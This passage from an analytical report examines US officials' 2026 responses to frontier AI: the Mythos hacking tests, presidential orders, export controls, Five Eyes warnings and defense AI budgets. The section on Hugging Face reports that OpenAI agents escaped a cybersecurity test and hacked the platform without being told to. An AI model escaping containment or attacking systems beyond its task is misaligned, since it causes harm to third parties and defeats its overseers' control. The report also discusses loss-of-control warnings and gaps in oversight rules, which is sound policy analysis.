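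Senator Mark Warner gave a much more dramatic account of what Rudd had told him privately. Arguing for mandatory testing of new models at a June 11 hearing, Warner said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An official who spoke anonymously to AP said that, in a joint test with Anthropic, Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*).

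Shashank Joshi, whose article in The Economist spread Warner's remark, also warned against taking it literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The testers presumably also started inside networks that an outside attacker would first have to reach. Still, finding holes within hours in systems the NSA itself protects is impressive. If Warner reported the conversation even roughly correctly, it is the best evidence that a model changed a senior official's mind in 2026, although it is secondhand and concerns hacking.

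Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's first chief AI officer, was more relaxed. He told Axios that the command was building systems to let its operators switch between models from any supplier, even "an open-source made-in-China model". Emil Michael later made a similar argument for not relying on Claude alone. Novotny also said that the command would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool" and would check that a model followed instructions before using it.

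The CIA said little about these models. Nextgov/FCW's *Advanced AI models bring government to 'reflection point,' CIA official says* reports one official's view, but "reflection point" is too vague to show what the agency expected next.

### The orders and warnings of June

On June 2, about two months after Mythos appeared, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the NSA's director decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and officials measure this with classified tests. Developers can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. Trump also gave the Secretary of War 30 days to make the defense of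 the department's networks a priority.

Hacking is the only ability that counts toward the threshold. An AI that matched the best human AI researchers but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it, though a model that good at programming would probably be good at hacking too. An official mainly worried about AI speeding up AI research would have asked for a second set of tests.

Three days later Trump signed the broader national security memorandum, NSPM-11, whose safeguards were at odds with Hegseth's line about "imperfect alignment". The White House predicts in the memorandum that AI will be "among the most transformative technologies to national security" in American history. Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. "Enduring" implies that he didn't expect rivals to catch up within months, but the measures that follow are about buying models faster,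 training staff, recruiting outside experts and protecting labs from theft, none of which depends on a lasting lead.

Two instructions in Trump's memorandum imply that AI will change quickly, though the memorandum doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or AI that improves itself. The Pentagon must review its directive on autonomous weapons every year to keep up with "rapidly evolving capabilities", and officials must plan secure computing centers for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". Trump also told the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI, which could improve future threat assessments. He set a deadline of September 3 for an updated weapons directive and a classified annex, either of which could go further than the public text.

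Much of the memorandum's discussion of control concerns suppliers. Trump required contracts or other measures to prevent any company from disabling or altering, without the government's approval, a system the military relies on. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, explained for the Council on Foreign Relations that the underlying problem is the government's dependence on technology that it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

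On June 12, ten days after the voluntary order, the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the more limited version that the company had just released to the public. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers in response. According to Straight Arrow, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to an AI model. More than 100 cybersecurity experts asked the administration to lift the restriction, writing that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If the experts were right, restricting one company's models would mostly have hurt the defenders who used them.

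Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that month that he was concerned about the "cyber weapons" companies were releasing, and gave Mythos as an example, according to C4ISRNET's *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*.

The most urgent warning came on June 22 from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and fundamentally transform both attack and defense, and it warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The NSA's cybersecurity director and the acting head of CISA both signed it.

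CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* interpreted the Five Eyes agencies' warning to mean that hacking abilities like those of Fable 5 would be widely available within the year, and noted that the agencies cited no secret evidence. The agencies advised organizations to fix known flaws faster, replace old systems and limit who can use important ones, and acknowledged that these steps "are not new".

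### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the incident. Serving defense and intelligence officials seem to have said very little about it publicly.

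Former officials were more forthcoming. Rob Joyce, the NSA's former cybersecurity director, called the break-in a "watershed moment" because it showed that AI agents could find and exploit software flaws (Jamison, *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations*, 2026). Former officials and security experts warned that aging systems, contractors and federal agencies' own AI could let AI agents into government networks the same way (Nextgov/FCW, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, 2026).

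Joyce's reason was about skill, but the incident also raised the question of control, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Novotny had said in April that Cyber Command would check a model's behavior before using it. That is a sensible rule, but it doesn't address harm during testing, which is when OpenAI's agents did their damage. Trump's June memorandum has a similar gap. It defines an AI incident as degraded performance, or lost or leaked data, whether from a malfunction or an attack. An agent that performs well but hacks a company it wasn't told to attack doesn't easily fit that definition.

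By late September, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) were calling for clear accountability and for safeguards to protect critical infrastructure from autonomous AI. They made this proposal to the government from outside it, in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*.

### The September warnings about self-improving AI

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that other researchers, including Anthropic's head of alignment science, supported the warning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that month that AI systems would probably drive more and more of their own development over the next few years.

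Paul Christiano, who had recently been head of safety at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, said that rapid acceleration could lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

Michael responded two days after Coxon's resignation, at a defense industry conference in Washington. He said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop" and attributed Coxon's message to "fear of data centers, fear of change", according to The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). He thought the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could deal with the potential harms.

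Michael rejected the danger more than the forecast. In the quoted remarks, he didn't say whether AI would soon automate AI research, and someone can expect superintelligence and be optimistic about it. But the free market would be a strange remedy to propose if he thought people might lose control of AI within a few years. He was also in a lawsuit with Anthropic, which gave him a reason to belittle a warning that many of its staff had endorsed.

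On the day Coxon resigned, the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a warning of their own about frontier models, accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation" (NSA, 2026). Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, which lets a company cheaply copy some of the other model's abilities. The agencies evidently thought American models were worth protecting, but the threat they described was foreign competitors copying them.

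In November 2026, two months after these warnings, the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office but did not change its mission. The department's AI strategy was still the one Hegseth had signed in January 2026.

### The new documents on the five tests

| Test | Executive order, June 2 | National security memorandum, June 5 | Five Eyes statement, June 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Fails. The threshold covers hacking only and is secret. | Fails. Calls AI transformative without naming a level of ability. | Partial credit for models beyond the industry's expectations. |
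| Date | Fails. | Fails. Its deadlines are for officials. | Passes for hacking: "months". |
| Break | Fails. | Fails. | Partial credit for progress faster than the industry expects. |
| Commitment | Fails. Early access is useful with current models. | Fails. New computing centers depend on later funding and would be useful anyway. | Hardly applies. |
| Control | Fails. | Partial credit for ordering research on controllable AI. | Fails. |

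The Five Eyes statement is the best of the three documents because its signatories gave a near date for what AI would be able to do, which the Pentagon's strategies and the yearly threat assessments had never done. But the date covers only one field, and the signatories wanted company boards to act, which gave them a reason to choose the most urgent wording they could defend. All three documents forecast fast but open-ended progress, and none expresses doubt about AGI.

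### Changed expectations, or a cyber problem

Officials may have come to expect far more from AI than their documents show. Strategies and budgets change slowly, and the January strategy was only three months old when Mythos appeared. Rudd's reported conversation with Warner suggests that at least one senior officer was more impressed in private than in public. The classified annex may contain judgments that the White House didn't want to publish.

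The government wasn't slow to act, which is a problem for this explanation. By June 22 it had issued two presidential documents, restricted exports of a model and joined a five-nation warning. Any official involved who had come to expect AGI had several chances to mention it, but the officials wrote about hacking, theft, faster adoption and dependence on suppliers. Michael had an even easier opportunity in September, when he was asked about self-improving AI.

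It therefore seems more likely that most officials saw a serious cyber problem, though they may have seen more than that, since the June memorandum calls AI transformative for national security as a whole. Hacking was also the area where officials could see progress directly. The NSA could run Mythos against its own networks and count the flaws it found, but nobody could demonstrate a future AGI. Officials who wait for that kind of evidence will respond to each new ability as it appears, whatever they privately think about AGI.

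The officials also had different jobs, so they would not necessarily agree. Rudd had to defend networks in which Mythos had just found vulnerabilities. Michael had to get AI to three million people quickly, and a warning that AI could kill everyone made that harder.

The NSA's classified tests could eventually help distinguish between the two explanations. The June order requires tests only of models' hacking ability. If the agency also began to measure how well models do AI research, that would be good evidence that its leaders expected AI to speed up its own development.

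## What the defense budget requests show, fiscal years 2024 to 2027

In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos, the Pentagon asked Congress for $58.5 billion for AI and related command systems in fiscal 2027. Two years earlier, it had asked for $1.8 billion for AI. The two figures cover different things, and at least three-quarters of the newer one depends on a bill that Congress may never pass. Taken at face value, the increase shows a larger change in what officials expected from AI than any other public document does.

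### From request to money

A budget request is only a proposal. Congress authorizes a program, usually in the NDAA, but funds it through a separate appropriation, which may provide less than the authorized amount or nothing.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request included about $1.1 trillion in discretionary money, which Congress provides through the yearly authorization and appropriations bills. Another $350 billion would be mandatory money from a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Priorities for the mandatory money included drones, AI and the Golden Dome missile shield.

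Budget planning for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, started around 2024, when the Defense Department was still trying out chatbots under Task Force Lima.

### Four years of AI figures

| Fiscal year | Amount | What it counts | Total request | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI | $842 billion | 0.2% |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | AI tools and platforms, workforce development, data management | $850 billion | 0.2% |
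| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $962 billion | 1.4% |
| 2027 | $58.5 billion | AI and joint command and control | $1,450 billion | 4.0% |
| 2027 | $54.0 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $1,450 billion | 3.7% |

(The total for 2024 is actual discretionary spending.)

The commonly cited request of $1.8 billion for artificial intelligence is correct for both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. The figure appears in the Department of Defense comptroller's slides, *FY2025 Budget Request*, and C4ISRNET (2024) reported that it matched the plan for fiscal 2024. The slides separately list $1.4 billion for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services.

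In the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025), the comptroller applied the $13.4 billion for fiscal 2026 to "autonomous and remotely operated systems". A drone that a pilot steers by radio is remotely operated but may contain no AI. The money is also spread across the whole budget, in 348 separate lines, according to Sherman's *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (2025). The figure is often misdescribed, as in CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025), which called it the first dedicated budget line for AI and autonomy.

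Most of that money was for vehicles. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* lists $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground systems. These make up about 90% of the total, leaving at most $1.4 billion for everything else, including software.

The reconciliation law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, added about $153 billion for defense. Deltek's *Artificial Intelligence Investments in the New Reconciliation Bill* identifies two AI items in the law's section on weapons production: $250 million for the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" of the Defense Department's testing and development infrastructure, and $250 million for Cyber Command. Other sections may also have paid for AI, but these two items come to about 0.3% of the law's defense money.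 Almost a year after the law passed, the department had obligated only half of the defense funds, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

### How much of the rise is real

The $1.8 billion figure for 2025 is for AI and the $13.4 billion figure for 2026 is mostly for drones, so the difference between them is not evidence of growth. Requested funding for autonomous systems, measured the same way in both years, rose from $13.4 billion in 2026 to $54.0 billion in 2027. Excluding $39.2 billion for a new drone initiative in 2027, the increase is about 10%.

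The most comparable AI figures are those for 2025 and 2027. The comptroller included command and control in the 2027 figure, and adding it to the 2025 figure gives $3.2 billion. Of the $58.5 billion for 2027, $46.0 billion is for a new computing program called the AI Arsenal. The remaining $12.5 billion is nearly four times the 2025 amount.

Even this comparison may overstate the growth. The $12.5 billion includes $6.8 billion for putting AI into platforms, systems and workflows, some of which the department may not have counted as AI spending in 2025. If it counted none of it, the comparable 2027 figure is $5.7 billion, about 1.8 times the 2025 amount. The request for existing kinds of AI work therefore seems to have at least roughly doubled, and perhaps quadrupled, while the whole request grew by about 70%.

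Definitions matter this much because AI is part of many other programs. Mike McCord, the comptroller in 2024, told reporters that AI was ingrained in "so many things" that a detailed breakdown was hard to produce. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the department's inventory of its AI activities left out some work, including classified work.

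Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* searched the research and purchasing accounts for keywords and found $20.9 billion in AI-related programs, more than 11 times the official figure. That total is probably much too high, because a keyword search counts a whole program even if AI is a small part of it. By the same measure, AI-related funding was almost unchanged from 2024 and $2.4 billion lower than in 2023. Paul Scharre has cited an estimate that AI makes up about 1% of the Pentagon's budget, which is between the official share for 2025 and Deltek's share of about 2.5%.

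### Drones, computing, software and models

The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) divides AI funding into four items and lists autonomous systems separately. The two categories total $112.5 billion.

| Use | Fiscal 2027 request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and other autonomous systems | $54.0 billion | 48% |
| Computing (the AI Arsenal) | $46.0 billion | 41% |
| Software and integration, including the Maven targeting system | $9.1 billion | 8% |
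| AI research and development | $2.2 billion | 2% |
| Not itemized | $1.2 billion | 1% |

The comptroller gives no separate figure for frontier models or for data. The comptroller mentions GenAI.mil as an example of AI investment but gives no dollar amount for it. The War Data Platform is one of the programs the money would support.

Much of the drone money would go to supporting drones rather than buying them. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems and $13.5 billion for a logistics network to support them. Another $4.5 billion would pay for software and testing so that autonomous systems can work together, and $4.3 billion for the people and training needed to use them. Most of the increase in drone funding would go to one small office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group. Its budget would rise from $225.9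 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

The same document includes another $500 million for the pace-setting projects in Hegseth's strategy. The department would use it to automate work it already does in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance.

The four lab awards of 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million, about 0.083% of the $961.6 billion the department requested for fiscal 2026. The department initially committed about $8 million of the $800 million.

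The Pentagon spends more on frontier models than these awards cover. Price is also a poor measure of importance, because software is cheap to copy and a license can cost far less than the work it affects.

### Whether Congress will pay for the AI Arsenal

The AI Arsenal is new, and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* found that one of its budget lines had received nothing in fiscal 2025 or 2026 and would get no discretionary money in 2027. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reported a $29.5 billion spending plan for the program. The $4.2 billion and $29.5 billion are probably parts of the $46.0 billion held in different accounts.

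All $46.0 billion depends on the reconciliation bill. *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reports that on November 12, Trump urged Republicans to pass the full $350 billion, and that Hegseth called that sum the minimum. But Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size is "not going to happen", according to *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026). He thought a smaller bill might still be possible, to cover costs from Venezuela and Iran.

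Senate appropriators have moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into their regular bill. Based on the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, about $56 billion of that appears to go to munitions contracts, Golden Dome and the F-35 fighter. That would leave at most $13 billion for everything else, so the AI Arsenal could get only a fraction of its requested funding this way, even if it got all of that. The list of priorities at the start of the summary doesn't include AI.

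The administration kept the AI Arsenal out of the regular budget, but this is weak evidence that officials thought the computers were unimportant. The administration also kept out $43.4 billion for munitions, which it clearly considered urgent after the war with Iran.

### What a budget that expected AGI would contain

A department that expected AGI within about five years would probably do at least four things with its money. It would build large secure computing centers, because AGI doing the work of many analysts or programmers would need a lot of computing power, some of it on classified networks. It would protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model, from theft. It would hire people to test each new model for dangerous abilities and unintended behavior. It would also reconsider weapons due in the 2030s, because it would expect AGI to exist by the time they entered service.

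In its budget request, the Defense Department seeks "government-owned AI supercomputing infrastructure within secure, hardened data centers", along with commercial computing that it can use when demand rises. The plan has three levels, from a central core down to computers in containers for forces in the field. Officials describe the core as a place to train models, so the department may intend to develop or adapt its own as well as run those made by others. The centers would also serve the intelligence agencies.

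The AI Arsenal is the largest public commitment to AI in any of these documents, but it doesn't pass the commitment test, because the computers would be useful with today's models. The department says that it buys processors in scattered clusters, which is inefficient and too expensive, and that a shared system would remove duplication. In September 2026 the head of the CDAO was already worried about running short of computing power for ordinary uses. A planner who expected GenAI.mil to keep growing, and agents to use far more computing power than chatbots, could justify a big program without considering AGI.

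The size is harder to explain that way. The request rose from no dedicated money to $46.0 billion in one year, for an organization whose best-known AI product helps with paperwork. Officials who asked for that much presumably expected AI to do much more. But the department calls it a "multi-year" investment, so the yearly spending would be lower. Some individual commercial data centers cost more than twice as much, and the sum is well below the roughly $120 billion a year that a government AGI program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost.

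The evidence on protecting model weights is weaker. The new data centers would meet the standards for handling the most sensitive intelligence, which would help protect any model inside them, but not the copies on the labs' own servers. The overview's section on protecting technology covers research theft, export licenses, foreign investment and the security of weapon systems, but not model weights. The request also includes $20.5 billion for cyberspace activities. Some of that could go to protecting the labs, although the comptroller's summary describes it as funding to defend the department, its contractors and critical infrastructure.

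The department promises resources to "objectively evaluate the performance of our AI tools in real time" and to test new autonomous systems, but it gives no amount or number of staff. It aims to find out which tools work, drop those that don't and deliver the rest faster. This would address some of Kane and Chaudhry's complaints about testing. However, the passage covers only checks on performance, not checks on whether a model hides what it is doing.

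The weapons plans show the least sign of preparation for AGI. The department wants to increase spending on the F-47, a crewed fighter still in development, from $3.5 billion to $5.0 billion, and to buy 85 F-35s instead of 47. It is paying for design work and parts for a new class of battleship so it can order the first in fiscal 2028. That ship would probably enter service in the 2030s and operate for decades. Army planners are accelerating research for what they call "Army 2040". The request sharply cuts money for the Navy's next fighter, but the overview doesn't connect the cut to AI.

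Some of these purchases would make sense even to someone who was sure AGI was coming. A country still needs defenses while it waits. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles might matter more, because they would still deter a rival that had gained an advantage in AI. The case is weaker for crewed aircraft, which AGI could plausibly pilot, and for large surface ships, which it might make much easier to find.

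The department changes its plans when it expects a new technology to do an old job better. In the same request, it ended funding for the E-7A, an aircraft that tracks other aircraft by radar, and asked for $7.7 billion for satellites that do similar work. The documents don't present one as a replacement for the other, but less money for an old approach and more for a new one is the pattern to look for with AI. AI has not led to comparable changes for headquarters staffs, crewed fighters or intelligence analysts.

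Emil Michael came closest to describing such a trade in June 2026, when, according to MeriTalk, he said the department might have to buy fewer traditional weapons without the reconciliation money. Cutting ships or aircraft to pay for the AI Arsenal would be much better evidence of high expectations than asking Congress to fund both. As of early December, the department hadn't announced any such cut.

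### The five-year projections

The Future Years Defense Program reveals almost nothing about plans for AGI, although it should be the best source because it covers the years in which some lab leaders expect AGI. The underlying data are classified, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the fiscal 2026 request came out without the customary five-year plan.

The public overview for fiscal 2027 gives a single total for the AI Arsenal and no spending schedule. The department does sometimes publish longer commitments for new technologies, and the same overview describes a five-year, $1.3 billion plan for biomanufacturing. Senate appropriators have told the department to show steadier plans across the five years covered by each request. If it complies, future budgets may show whether it plans to expand, shrink or end the computing program after the first payment.

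Even in a complete projection, the figure for AI in 2031 would be a rough guess, because officials can be far off about their own budget for the following year. In June 2025 a senior defense official guessed that national defense spending would stay at about a trillion dollars in 2027 and beyond, "unless the President's tone changes". Ten months later the administration asked for about $1.5 trillion.

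### Reasons to distrust the inference

Spending is only indirect evidence of what people expect, and the public budget leaves out a good deal. The mandatory request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", which the department says "will accelerate disruptive capabilities". It gives no other public details. The money could be for cyberweapons, targeting or something like the sabotage of rival AI projects that Hendrycks and his co-authors described. The request is larger than the amount the comptroller left unitemized in the AI total, so at least part of it must fall under another item or outside the total. From outside, a classified program to prepare for AGI might look the same as a program for better drone targeting.

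Budget lag explains the omissions in the earlier requests better than those in the 2027 request. The department wrote its 2024 and 2025 requests too early to respond fully to ChatGPT, and the 2026 request had mostly taken shape before the lab awards. But the AI Arsenal went from nothing to $46.0 billion in one budget cycle, which shows that leaders can add a huge program late when they want one. They could have added money for evaluators or for protecting model weights in the same way, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

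The third objection is that the companies are paying for AGI themselves. In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth openly counts on private investment in AI, and the department would gain little by duplicating research that labs already fund. Even officials who were certain of AGI by 2030 might therefore spend very little on models, so the small lab awards and the $2.2 billion for research are weak evidence of what officials expect. Private investment doesn't explain the weapons plans, however, because the government decides whether the Navy still needs a battleship.
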